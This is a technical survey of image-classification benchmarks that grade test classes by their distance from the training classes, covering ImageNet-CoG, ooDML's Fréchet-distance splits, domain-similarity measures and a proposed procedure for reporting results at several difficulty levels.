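In an invented hierarchy of 1,000 classes, fox, wolf, salmon and bathtub have nothing below them, so each has p = 1/1000. With logarithms to base 10, each has an information content of 3. Fox and wolf share a category of 10 classes, whose information content is 2, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. Fox and salmon share a category of 100 classes, which gives 0.33. Fox and bathtub share only the root, which gives 0. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the similarity because it cancels out.

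Each candidate's score is its highest similarity to any training class. If the training classes were wolf, salmon and bathtub, fox would score 0.67, its similarity to wolf. A class with one close relative in the training set scores the same as a class with fifty equally close relatives. Sariyildiz and colleagues ranked all 5,146 candidates by this score and divided them into five levels of 1,000, leaving the other 146 in small gaps between levels. Level 1 is the closest to the training classes and level 5 the most distant.

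### The test and the models

Every class has 50 test images and between 732 and 1,300 training images, so each level has about 1.1 million training images, close to ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million. Sariyildiz and colleagues also ran a version with exactly 732 training images per class and reached the same conclusions.

The backbone stays fixed, and a logistic regression uses its features to separate all 1,000 classes of a level at once, so random guessing scores 0.1%. The regression trains on either all the training images or a random sample of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 per class. The researchers chose its settings on a fifth of the training images. With one training image per class, the validation images presumably came from outside that sample.

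The reference model is an ordinary ResNet-50. Ten other models have different architectures, including vision transformers and networks designed by an automated search. Another ten are ResNet-50s trained by self-supervision, without labels. Six are ResNet-50s trained with extra regularisation, and four models were trained on additional web images. The table gives the reference model's accuracy in percent.

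| Images per class | ImageNet-1K | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 42.4 | 33.8 | 30.7 | 29.1 | 23.4 |
| 16 | 71.0 | 53.2 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 33.8 |
| All | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 52.0 |

With one image per class, accuracy on level 5 is less than half the accuracy on level 1. The levels contain equal numbers of classes but are not equally spaced in difficulty. With all the images, accuracy falls by only 0.9 points between levels 3 and 4, but by 6.1 between levels 4 and 5.

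### Which models gain and lose

The next table compares some of the models. DeiT-S is a vision transformer about the same size as ResNet-50, and the distilled DeiT-B is nearly four times as large. Distillation means training a network to imitate another network's outputs. MEAL-v2 is a ResNet-50 that was also trained this way. NAT-M4 is a small network found by automated search. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels.

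| Model | ImageNet-1K, all images | Level 1, all | Level 5, all | Level 1, one image | Level 5, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 52.0 | 25.9 | 12.2 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 74.8 | 71.1 | 57.6 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| MoCo-v2 (self-supervised) | 70.1 | 67.1 | 52.3 | 19.7 | 9.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 31.7 | 13.9 |
| DeiT-B, distilled | 84.2 | 73.7 | 57.5 | 34.6 | 16.0 |
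| NAT-M4 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 54.6 | 32.3 | 15.3 |
| MEAL-v2 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 52.2 | 30.8 | 13.1 |
| CutMix | 78.3 | 64.8 | 45.8 | 29.1 | 11.4 |
| CLIP (web data) | 73.4 | 69.8 | 56.7 | 22.7 | 15.9 |

With all the training images, self-supervised models do better relative to the reference ResNet-50 as the distance grows. None of the ten beats it on the training classes, but six beat it on every level, and eight beat it on level 5. DINO ranks 17th of the 31 models on ImageNet-1K, sixth on level 1 and first on level 5, practically tied with the much larger DeiT-B.

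Models that owe their high ImageNet-1K scores to a new architecture or to regularisation tend instead to fall in rank. From level 1 to level 5, DeiT-S drops from 15th place to 24th, NAT-M4 from fourth to tenth, and MEAL-v2 from joint ninth to 19th. CutMix raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.5 points on the training classes but lowers it by 3.1 points on level 1 and 6.2 on level 5. ResNet-50 with CutMix is already last on level 1, although it ranks 11th by ImageNet-1K accuracy.

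With one labelled image per class, the ten self-supervised models take the last ten places on level 1. They still gain on the reference model, a ResNet-50, as the distance grows, but from a much lower starting point. DINO rises from 26th on level 1 to 13th on level 5, while DeiT-B comes first on both. The table shows DINO's lead over the ResNet-50 in percentage points.

| Images per class | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
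|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.1 | −3.1 | −2.0 | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| 4 | −5.7 | −3.2 | −1.3 | −1.1 | +1.9 |
| 16 | −1.9 | −0.3 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +4.4 |
| 64 | +0.8 | +2.1 | +3.2 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| All | +3.2 | +4.1 | +4.2 | +4.5 | +5.6 |

ResNet-50 would lead DINO by nearly six points on a 4-shot benchmark with classes close to ImageNet-1K, but would trail it by two on one with distant classes. Training with labels probably draws images of the same class together, so that one example represents its class fairly well. This should help most when the new classes resemble the training classes.

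On level 5, the transformer DeiT-S is less accurate than ResNet-50 with all the images, but 1.2 to 1.8 points more accurate with up to 128 images per class. Sariyildiz and colleagues report a gain of 3 to 4 points for transformers in this setting, which matches only the distilled version of DeiT-S.

### Better supervised training

DINO and ResNet-50 differ in more than their use of labels. DINO also trains on many crops of each image and places a small network, called a projector, between the backbone and the loss. The projector is discarded after training. In *No Reason for No Supervision* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2022), the same group added both techniques to ordinary training with labels. They tested the resulting ResNet-50s on the five levels and eight smaller datasets. Many of these models beat DINO both on ImageNet-1K and on average across the other datasets.

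The projector had the larger effect on new classes. Adding one with a single hidden layer raised the average transfer score, measured in log-odds, from 0.25 to 1.15 and left ImageNet-1K accuracy at almost 80%. With three hidden layers, the score rose to 1.33, but ImageNet-1K accuracy fell to 77.5%. Training for 800 epochs without the extra crops brought no significant gain, so DINO's advantage in 2021 probably came from the projector and the extra crops rather than from longer training or training without labels.

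The reversal has persisted in newer models. *UNIC* (Sarıyıldız, Weinzaepfel and colleagues, 2024) compared two base-size vision transformers, DINO and the label-trained DeiT-III. DeiT-III scored higher on ImageNet-1K (83.6% to 77.7%), but DINO scored higher on average over 15 other test sets, including the five levels (72.4% to 68.5%). A network trained to imitate both reached 82.7% on ImageNet-1K and 74.2% on the other sets, so high accuracy on familiar classes doesn't have to reduce accuracy on new ones.

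### Are the higher levels harder for other reasons?

Accuracy could also fall from level to level because the later classes are harder to tell apart or have worse labels. CLIP offers a rough check because it didn't train on ImageNet-1K. Its accuracy still drops by 13.1 points between levels 1 and 5, compared with 15.9 for ResNet-50, so much of ResNet-50's drop may have little to do with distance from its training classes. The check is imperfect because the web images CLIP trained on may also include more pictures of things that resemble ImageNet-1K's classes. CLIP is also the only model whose accuracy doesn't fall at every step, contrary to the claim by Sariyildiz and colleagues. It rises from 63.5% on level 3 to 64.0% on level 4.

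The ranking method could well make the later levels finer-grained. If a branch of WordNet, such as trees, contains no training class, then the smallest category that includes both a species and its nearest training class is the same for every species in the branch. Species with no subcategories therefore get exactly the same Lin similarity and usually land in the same level, where the classifier has to tell them all apart. Level 1 classes are more likely to be scattered among the many branches that ImageNet-1K covers.

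Sariyildiz and colleagues compared their WordNet levels with others made from the same 5,000 classes, ordered by the similarity of the classes' names and descriptions in word2vec, a language model. ResNet-50's accuracy fell less steeply on the word2vec levels. The researchers suggest that WordNet captures similarity of meaning better, but the same result would appear if the WordNet levels grouped together more classes that are hard to tell apart.

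Their best evidence for an effect of distance comes from fine-tuning. They trained all of ResNet-50's weights on each level separately and compared the results with those from fixed features. The fixed features fell further behind as the levels became more distant. A difficult set of classes should lower both results, so this growing gap is better evidence than the fall in accuracy alone. It still doesn't completely separate distance from difficulty, because fine-tuning may help more when classes are very alike.

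The researchers also looked for unlabelled examples of the test classes in ImageNet-1K. They applied classifiers trained on one set of classes to images from the other and inspected the images classified with over 99% confidence, about 2.7% of the total. Several of these showed an object that had arguably appeared in the network's training data under a different label. The researchers concluded that such cases were too few to affect their findings. That seems reasonable for comparing models, but the check doesn't show whether wrong labels are more common at some levels than at others.

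### Other distances and newer models

Distance in meaning is only a rough guide to how different two classes look, as with the orangutan and macaque. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports a high correlation between distances in ResNet-50's features and distances in WordNet, but WordNet distance can still be badly wrong about how different individual classes look. Such errors matter less in a level of 1,000 classes than in a test set of twenty.

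*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) instead calculates distances between classes by comparing the final-layer weights that ten pretrained ImageNet classifiers learned for each class. The study uses these distances for objects on unusual backgrounds. Ordering unseen classes this way would first require training classifiers on those classes, and the oracle features of Sbai and colleagues have the same drawback.

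A measure based on class names avoids that requirement. *What Remains OOD?* (2026), a benchmark of 560 concepts for vision-language models, measures how similar each concept is to its nearest ImageNet-1K class in CLIP's text space. The similarities range from 0.42 to 0.94 and average 0.71. The paper describes this measure as specific to one reference set and one encoder, and the same limit applies to the five levels.

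The levels are meaningful only for a model trained on ImageNet-1K alone. If a network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, every test class may be a training class, and if it was trained on web images, nobody can tell which classes are new. Sariyildiz and colleagues warned of this problem in their own four web-trained models. This limitation probably explains why the benchmark seems to have been little used in 2025 and 2026.

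The same idea could work with a different starting point if the pretraining data is public. *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training* (Chen et al., 2025) tested vision-language models on concepts missing from their pretraining data. The models' image features still separated the new classes well, but the models failed to match the images to the right names. A few labelled images may therefore be enough for a model to recognise a class whose name it has not learned.

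## Retrieval splits made steadily harder by swapping classes

ImageNet-CoG's levels only work for networks trained on the standard ImageNet classes. *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* (Milbich, Roth and colleagues, 2021) uses a method that works on any labelled dataset. It starts from the dataset's usual class split and swaps classes between the training and test sets until their images are far apart. The paper's benchmark, ooDML, mainly tests image retrieval on unseen classes but also has a few-shot version.

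The retrieval score, Recall@1, is the percentage of test images whose most similar other image in the test set has the same class. The network never trains on the test classes, but every other test image serves as a labelled example. In CUB's usual test set of 100 bird species, each photograph has about 58 others of its own species. Stanford Online Products, which has photographs of items for sale, is closer to a few-shot test because each photograph has only about four matches among more than 11,000 products. The third dataset, Cars, has 196 car models.

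### The Fréchet distance between two image sets

Milbich and colleagues measured train-test distance with the Fréchet distance, which researchers mostly use to judge image generators. They took the features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The formula treats each set of feature vectors as a Gaussian cloud with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction:

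$$d=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The first term compares the centres of the two clouds and the second compares their shapes. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where m is the mean and σ the standard deviation, as Wu (2026) explains in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*.

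In an invented example with one feature and one image per class, the training classes are at 1, 2 and 9 and the test classes at 3, 8 and 10. The means are 4 and 7, and the standard deviations are about 3.56 and 2.94. The distance is therefore 3² + 0.62², or about 9.4, and almost all of it comes from the difference between the means.

The table compares three cases for each dataset. In the first, training and test images come from the same classes.

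| Split | CUB | Cars | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same classes on both sides | 4.87 | 2.33 | 0.98 |
| Default class split | 52.62 | 8.59 | 3.43 |
| Hardest constructed split | 173.9 | 123.0 | 235.1 |

In the default splits of Cars and Online Products, the training and test sets are barely further apart than two samples of the same classes, relative to how far apart they could be. Only the hardest split of Online Products has a distance above 200. CUB's default split is milder than its hardest one, but its distance is still eleven times the same-class figure. The way classes are sorted may explain why CUB differs from Cars. Both put the first half of an alphabetical list in training and the rest in the test set, but CUB sorts its birds by the last word of their names, so all the sparrows and warblers are test classes. Cars sorts its models by manufacturer, so most types of car appear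 in both sets.

The same-class distances are above zero partly because the usual estimate is too high when the number of images is limited. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that for Gaussian data this error can grow with the square of the number of features and is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images. Of the three datasets, CUB has the fewest images and the highest same-class distance, while Online Products has the most images and the lowest distance.

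Milbich and colleagues warn that distances from different datasets may not be comparable. *MSAlign* (2026), a study of molecules, addresses a similar problem by dividing a split's distance by the average distance between random halves of the same data. Dividing the default distances by the same-class distances in this way gives ratios of 10.8 for CUB, 3.7 for Cars and 3.5 for Online Products. But a dataset with more images would get a higher ratio for the same real distance, because its same-class distance would be lower.

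### Swapping classes, then removing them

Recalculating the full distance for every possible exchange would be slow, so the construction uses only the means. Each class C on one side gets the score

$$s(C)=\|\mu_C-\mu_{\text{own}}\|-\|\mu_C-\mu_{\text{other}}\|,$$

where μ_C is the mean of the class, μ_own the mean of its own side and μ_other the mean of the other side. A high score means that the class resembles the other side more than its own. At each step, the program exchanges the highest-scoring classes of the two sides and recalculates the means. It swaps two classes per step on CUB and Cars and 1,000 on Online Products, and continues until swapping no longer increases the distance.

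In the example, the training class at 9 is 5 from the training mean and 2 from the test mean, so it scores 3. The other two training classes score −3. The test class at 3 also scores 3. Swapping these two classes leaves 1, 2 and 3 in training and 8, 9 and 10 in the test set. The means become 2 and 9, and the distance rises from 9.4 to 49. Every class now has a negative score, so swapping stops.

The program can increase the distance further by removing the training classes closest to the test mean and the test classes closest to the training mean. In the example, removing 3 and 8 moves the means to 1.5 and 9.5 and raises the distance to 64. Milbich and colleagues continued removing classes only while at least half of the original data remained.

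They chose splits from the resulting sequences to cover the range of distances fairly evenly, with eight each for Cars and Online Products and nine for CUB. The default splits of Cars and Online Products are the easiest of their eight. On CUB, they also reversed the swapping, which gave two splits easier than the default, at distances of 19.2 and 28.5. Changing a few classes at a time gives finer control than Arnold and Sha's clustering method.

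### Accuracy as the distance grows

The study compares eight ways to train a ResNet-50 initialized with ImageNet weights. Margin and Multisimilarity train the network by comparing images with each other. ArcFace and ProxyAnchor compare each image with proxies, which are learned vectors that each represent a class. R-Margin and Uniform Prior encourage more varied or evenly spread features. DiVA combines several kinds of features, including some learned without labels, and S2SD uses self-distillation, in which a network learns partly from its own outputs. The table gives Recall@1 in percent, averaged over five training runs.

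| Method | CUB, easiest | CUB, default | CUB, hardest | Cars, default | Cars, hardest | Products, default | Products, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2SD | 78.93 | 69.24 | 63.02 | 87.93 | 72.62 | 79.95 | 70.19 |
| DiVA | 77.74 | 67.97 | 61.91 | 86.74 | 70.43 | 79.76 | 70.30 |
| ProxyAnchor | 77.30 | 66.64 | 60.44 | 85.27 | 66.35 | 79.73 | 68.07 |
| R-Margin | 77.04 | 67.10 | 60.52 | 85.21 | 69.20 | 79.42 | 70.21 |
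| Uniform Prior | 76.53 | 67.67 | 60.84 | 84.56 | 66.69 | 79.42 | 69.65 |
| Multisimilarity | 76.44 | 66.36 | 58.20 | 84.33 | 66.01 | 79.31 | 69.98 |
| Margin | 76.20 | 65.78 | 58.59 | 83.89 | 64.77 | 79.39 | 69.71 |
| ArcFace | 76.10 | 65.19 | 58.53 | 81.73 | 62.55 | 79.61 | 67.89 |

From the easiest split to the hardest, every method loses 16 to 18 points on CUB, 15 to 19 on Cars and 9 to 12 on Online Products. On Cars and Online Products, accuracy falls at every step. On CUB, six of the eight methods score slightly higher on the hardest split than on the one before it, although Milbich and colleagues say that accuracy falls monotonically on every dataset.

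Equal increases in distance don't make the test harder by equal amounts. On CUB, S2SD loses 9.7 points as the distance rises by 33, from the easiest split to the default, but only 6.2 more as it rises by another 121.

The ranking of the methods is fairly stable on CUB and Cars, where S2SD is always first and DiVA nearly always second. On Online Products, ProxyAnchor falls from third to seventh and ArcFace from fourth to last. ArcFace leads Multisimilarity by 0.3 points on the default split and trails it by 2.1 on the hardest. Their order changes between distances of 53.5 and 99.4. The standard deviation between training runs is at most 0.14 points for either method on these two splits, and Online Products has thousands of test classes, so the reversal is unlikely to be luck. Proxies alone probably don't explain the reversal, since ProxyAnchor stays in the middle of the ranking on the hardest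 splits of CUB and Cars.

Milbich and colleagues also conclude that differences between methods matter more as the distance between training and test classes grows. On Cars, S2SD's lead over ArcFace grows from 6.2 points on the default split to 10.1 on the hardest. But S2SD goes from making 34% fewer errors than ArcFace to only 27% fewer, so the wider gap in points may just reflect the larger number of errors both methods make on the hardest split.

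Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 gave diminishing gains, and accuracy fell by similar amounts with all three as the splits got harder. The researchers also tested networks that hadn't been trained on these datasets. BiT, a ResNet-50 variant tested with ImageNet and ImageNet-21K pretraining, beat the best specialised method on CUB but was well behind on the other two datasets. CUB shares some classes with ImageNet, which may have helped. CLIP came close to the specialised methods on Cars only when the distance was large, and none of the general networks came close on Online Products.

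These results come from 2021 models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 92.4% on CUB and 95.0% on Cars with a linear classifier on fixed features, but that classifier is trained on labelled images of the classes it is tested on. Retrieval papers still use the default splits. For example, *CouCE* (2026) and *Learning to Align Generative Appearance Priors for Fine-grained Image Retrieval* (2026) both train on the first 100 species of CUB.

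### One score for the whole curve

To compare methods with a single number, Milbich and colleagues calculated the area under the curve of accuracy against distance, which they call the Aggregated Generalization Score. They first rescale the distances so that a dataset's easiest split is at 0 and its hardest at 1. If split i has rescaled distance x_i and Recall@1 R_i, joining the points with straight lines gives

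$$\text{AGS}=\sum_i \frac{R_i+R_{i+1}}{2}\,(x_{i+1}-x_i).$$

The result is a weighted average of the accuracies, where each split's weight depends on the gaps to its neighbours. The formula gives 80.2% for S2SD on Cars, which matches the published score. On Online Products, the default split has a weight of only about 5% and the hardest about 10%.

S2SD has the highest score on all three datasets, with 67.7% on CUB, 80.2% on Cars and 75.1% on Online Products. It leads DiVA by only 0.1 points on Online Products, where DiVA is slightly better on the hardest split. The score doesn't show which splits a method does worse on. ArcFace trails Multisimilarity by 0.7 points on Online Products, although it was ahead on the default split. Because scores are rescaled separately for each dataset, equal scores on CUB and Cars don't mean that a method is equally robust to distance between training and test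 classes.

### Two or five labelled images of each test class

In the few-shot experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the network's last layer on two or five labelled images of every test class. They measured Recall@1 on the remaining test images and averaged the results over ten random choices of labelled images. All the test classes were present at once, whereas a 5-way task includes only five. They left out Online Products because it has so few images per class.

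The table gives the number of percentage points that fine-tuning added, with the easiest split first and the hardest second.

| Method | CUB, two images | CUB, five images | Cars, two images | Cars, five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 1.0 / 4.0 | 3.5 / 8.4 | 3.2 / 8.2 | 5.9 / 13.4 |
| Multisimilarity | 2.2 / 4.5 | 4.5 / 8.8 | 2.4 / 7.5 | 5.5 / 13.0 |
| DiVA | 0.2 / 1.6 | 1.3 / 4.0 | 2.3 / 5.0 | 3.8 / 9.3 |
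| S2SD | 0.7 / 2.8 | 0.5 / 6.0 | 1.7 / 5.2 | 2.9 / 7.8 |

The labelled images help most on the distant splits, and they help weaker methods more than stronger ones. With five images per class, ArcFace's accuracy on Cars rises from 77.8% to 83.7% on the easiest split and from 56.2% to 69.6% on the hardest. The gap between those splits shrinks from 21.6 points to 14.1.

Fine-tuning did not improve every measure. The researchers also calculated mean average precision, which measures how high images of the right class rank in the full list of results. After fine-tuning with two images per class, ArcFace's score fell on the four easiest CUB splits.

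The networks in these experiments also started out weaker than those in the main test. Before fine-tuning, ArcFace scored 56.2% on the hardest Cars split, compared with 62.6% in the main test. A likely reason is that the networks in these experiments had less training data. CompVis, the research group behind the paper, explains in its code release that the few-shot experiments used training data divided into training and validation parts.

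The gains are much smaller when measured against scores in the main test. On the hardest CUB split, S2SD reaches 63.6% with five labelled images per class, only half a point above its main-test score with no labelled images, and DiVA scores 0.6 points below its equivalent main-test score. On the hardest Cars split, fine-tuned networks beat their counterparts in the main test by 1.8 to 7.1 points. Much of the benefit of the labelled images on CUB may therefore have been to make up for a weaker starting network.

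### What changes besides the distance

The distances come from one network, so the splits might be hard only in that network's features. To check this, Milbich and colleagues repeated the construction with several self-supervised networks and took splits from the same steps. After rescaling, the distances grew in much the same way with every network. This gives the method some support, but two networks could show similar growth while moving different classes. A stronger check would compare the class lists, or test whether accuracy also falls on splits built with another network.

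The Fréchet distance has other limits as a measure of difficulty. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) lists several criticisms of its usual form, including that the features it uses fail tests for a Gaussian distribution and largely reflect ImageNet's classes. Milbich and colleagues suggest that it may also stop being informative at large distances. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, all six combinations had distances between 349 and 386, although birds, cars and household goods differ from one another in very different ways.

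Swapping also makes the classes within each side more alike, as the computed splits of Arnold and Sha did. If the two sides are equal in size, the variance of the whole dataset is

$$V=\frac{V_{\text{train}}+V_{\text{test}}}{2}+\frac{\|\mu_{\text{train}}-\mu_{\text{test}}\|^2}{4},$$

where each variance is the average squared distance of the images from their mean. Swapping doesn't change which images are in the dataset, so V stays the same. When the means move apart, the average variance within the two sides has to fall. In the example with six classes, it drops from 10.7 to 0.7 with a single swap.

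The network may learn less from a less varied training set, and more similar test classes are harder to tell apart. Either could lower accuracy on the harder splits even if train-test distance had no effect. The formula doesn't show whether the training or test classes lose more variance, or how much this matters on real photographs, and the published results don't separate these effects.

Removing classes also complicates the results because it can take away up to half of the data. Training on fewer classes usually produces worse features, which would lower accuracy. A smaller test set raises accuracy, since each image has fewer wrong images to be confused with. The smaller test set could explain why most methods improve slightly on the hardest CUB split, although the distance rises from 152.0 to 173.9.

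Having fewer images also inflates the measured distance, but probably not by much. If CUB's same-class distance of 4.87 were entirely estimation error, halving the number of images would add only about five to a distance of 173.9. The effect on accuracy could be larger. Removing the same number of classes at random would measure this effect, but Milbich and colleagues report no such control.

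## Reporting results at several difficulty levels

Most few-shot papers report one accuracy per dataset, measured on a single class split. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification*, from November 2026, tests its encoder on miniImageNet's usual twenty test classes, where it beats a re-run of ProtoNet by 4.5 points in the 1-shot test and 3.3 in the 5-shot test. Both networks used the same random seed and settings, and gaps that large would probably survive a new draw of twenty classes. But this result doesn't show whether the gain would hold for classes that are further from the training classes or more like each other.

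The argument for testing at several difficulty levels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Measured accuracy depends on the class split, including how similar the classes are and whether pretraining has covered them.
2. The order of methods sometimes depends on the split too.
3. A benchmark's designer doesn't know in advance which classes a user will need to recognise.
4. A result on one split therefore supports only a claim about classes like the ones in that split.

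Four of the earlier cases support the first premise. Accuracy fell by more than ten points when researchers held out whole superclasses of CIFAR-100, trained on random classes instead of birds before testing on CUB, regrouped tieredImageNet's test classes into more closely related tasks, or made CLIP forget the test classes.

Three changes in ranking support the second premise. ProtoNet and an ordinary classifier switched order between two splits of CIFAR-100, as did DINO and ResNet-50 across the five ImageNet levels, and ArcFace and Multisimilarity as the Fréchet distance grew on Online Products. Redrawing twenty test classes also reversed small gaps, but those reversals were due to chance, and using more classes or more draws would reduce them.

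Method rankings only sometimes change with difficulty. The six methods on tieredImageNet and the 13 on CLIP mostly kept their order, and the methods in each comparison shared a backbone. The three reversals above all involve networks with different training. Results at several difficulty levels are therefore more likely to affect a choice between backbones than a choice between classifiers that use the same one.

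The third premise is the easiest to accept, because applications differ in how similar their classes are. Bennequin and colleagues had to match printed circuit boards to reference numbers, while a blind person may want a phone to tell keys from a mug.

Even if all three premises are true, difficulty levels are the right remedy only if users can work out roughly which level their own classes belong to. They often can. For example, an engineer with a few photographs of each circuit board can measure how close the boards are to one another in a network's features, and how far they are from the training classes. Users who can't do this learn from the levels only how much accuracy might vary.

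### Distance and difficulty can point in different directions

A single difficulty scale would mix train-test distance with everything else that makes classes hard to recognise. Oh et al. (2022) measured the two separately for eight datasets in *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty*. They wanted to know when to pretrain a network on labelled ImageNet images and when to pretrain it on an unlabelled fifth of the target dataset.

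To measure domain similarity, they averaged the features of each class and calculated the earth mover's distance (EMD) between ImageNet and the target dataset. This is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the first set of class averages to turn it into the second, with each class weighted by its number of images. To measure few-shot difficulty, they trained a network with labels on a fifth of the target dataset, then recorded its percentage accuracy A on 5-way 5-shot tasks from the remaining images. The two scores are

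$$\text{similarity}=e^{-0.01\,\text{EMD}},\qquad \text{difficulty}=e^{-0.01\,A}.$$

For CUB, the EMD is 18.91 and A is 64.03, which gives a similarity of 0.828 and a difficulty of 0.527. The table shows four of the eight datasets, with 5-way 5-shot accuracy in percent for each kind of pretraining. CropDisease contains photographs of diseased plants, and ChestX contains chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Similarity to ImageNet | Few-shot difficulty | ImageNet with labels | Own images without labels |
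|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.834 | 0.442 | 79.22 | 80.43 |
| CUB | 0.828 | 0.527 | 83.93 | 47.36 |
| CropDisease | 0.803 | 0.370 | 92.81 | 97.46 |
| ChestX | 0.800 | 0.676 | 25.51 | 28.36 |

Places and CUB are almost equally similar to ImageNet, but pretraining on ImageNet is slightly worse on Places and 37 points better on CUB. CropDisease and ChestX are also about equally distant from ImageNet, but pretraining on the dataset's own images removes 65% of the errors on CropDisease and only 4% on ChestX. A benchmark that graded these datasets only by their similarity to ImageNet would put each pair at the same level and average two very different results.

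Few-shot difficulty also has problems as a measure. Oh and colleagues describe it as based on an empirical upper bound, but the network pretrained on ImageNet scores 20 points above that bound on CUB. A fifth of CUB is only about 12 photographs per species, compared with about 340 per class for Places, so CUB may seem difficult partly because the network trained on it had so little data. ImageNet also contains birds, which probably helped the network pretrained on it. A fair comparison of difficulty levels has to control the amount of data and the class overlap as well as the two main axes.

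### A procedure for reporting

The earlier experiments suggest a procedure with six steps.

1. **Choose one axis**, either train-test distance or granularity, and state how it was measured.
2. **Hold the other axis and the amount of data fixed.** To vary distance, keep the test tasks and change the training classes, with the same number of classes and images at each level. To vary granularity, keep the backbone and the test classes, and regroup those classes into tasks.
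3. **Draw several splits at each level**, so that one lucky set of classes can't decide the result.
4. **Choose validation classes at the same level as the test classes**, because the best snapshot or learning rate for nearby classes may be a poor choice for distant ones.
5. **Declare all pretraining data**, and describe any search for the test classes in it.
6. **Compare methods on the same tasks**, and give a confidence interval for the difference at each level.

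The results of Setlur and colleagues give a rough idea of how many splits are enough. When they redrew twenty test classes, the gap between two methods had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With m independent draws, the 95% interval for the average gap is about ±1.18/√m, so six draws would give ±0.48 points. Draws from the same dataset overlap, so the real interval would be somewhat wider.

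Some datasets have too few test classes to report results at several difficulty levels. MiniImageNet's twenty test classes include only four members of the dog family: golden retriever, malamute, dalmatian and African hunting dog. Bennequin and colleagues used tieredImageNet because they could not draw any fine-grained five-class task from miniImageNet's test classes.

### Two methods on four levels

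This example uses invented scores for methods A and B on the same tests at four equally spaced levels of train-test distance. Level 1 is the closest to the training classes.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Mean | Slope per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 71.25 | −13.5 |
| Method B | 85 | 79 | 69 | 58 | 72.75 | −9.1 |
| A minus B | +5 | +1 | −4 | −8 | −1.50 | −4.4 |

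Researchers who tested only at level 1 would correctly recommend A for their test classes, while those who tested only at level 4 would correctly recommend B for theirs.

B's mean is 1.5 points higher than A's, although A leads on half of the levels. This result depends on which levels the designer included. Without level 4, A has the higher mean, by 78.3% to 77.7%. It also depends on the designer's choice to weight the levels equally. If 40% of a user's tasks are at level 1, 30% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, A would average 78.0% and B 77.3%.

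The slope is the change in accuracy per level along the best-fitting straight line. It shows that A loses accuracy faster, but does not measure how accurate either method is. A program that guesses at random among five classes scores 20% at every level, so its slope is zero and it beats both methods by this measure.

Even the differences in points can mislead, because a larger lead can mean a smaller relative reduction in errors. A's five-point lead at level 1 means it makes a third fewer errors than B (10 instead of 15 per hundred images). B leads by eight points at level 4 but makes only 16% fewer errors than A (42 instead of 50).

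The full rows avoid these problems and take up little space. Readers can see that the order changes between levels 2 and 3, and that the one-point gap at level 2 is too small to show which classifier is more accurate unless the confidence interval is narrow.

### Graded and grouped splits in use

Many papers already divide their results into groups. Li and colleagues, for example, report separate results for standard datasets, fine-grained datasets of birds, cars and dogs, and the distant domains of scenes and chest X-rays. These groups are useful, but they also differ in image quality, number of training classes and subject matter, so a drop in accuracy from one group to another can't be attributed to any single difference.

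In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) graded the classes within each dataset instead. Their Semantic Shift Benchmark tests whether a classifier can tell that an image belongs to none of its training classes. For CUB, they used 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, to compare 100 known species with 100 unknown ones, then sorted the unknown species into 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard.

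In this benchmark, a species is hard if it closely resembles a known species, because a classifier can easily mistake it for that species. In few-shot classification, however, classes close to the training classes are usually easier. Benchmarks should therefore label their levels with the measured distance from the training classes as well as with words like "easy" and "hard".

The definition of distance also affects which classes count as distant. For ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues ranked the unknown classes by their total distance in the hierarchy from all 1,000 training classes, while ImageNet-CoG uses only the most similar training class. A class that closely resembles one training class but no others would be distant by the first measure and close by the second.

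The table compares two methods. MLS uses the highest raw output of an ordinary classifier to measure how familiar an image is. For each class, ARPL+ learns a point in feature space that represents everything outside that class. The scores are the percentage of times a method rates a random image of a known class as more familiar than a random image of an unknown one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Birds, easy | Birds, hard | Aircraft, easy | Aircraft, hard | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard |
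|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 88.3 | 79.3 | 90.7 | 82.3 | 78.7 | 72.8 |
| ARPL+ | 83.5 | 75.5 | 87.0 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 74.0 |

Scores fall by 5 to 9 points from the easy level to the hard one, but the same method leads at both levels of each dataset, and the ranking changes only between datasets. On this evidence, reporting the levels separately wouldn't have changed anyone's choice of method, although it does show how much accuracy to expect at each level. The results have only two levels, with medium species counted as hard, so they don't show where accuracy starts to fall.

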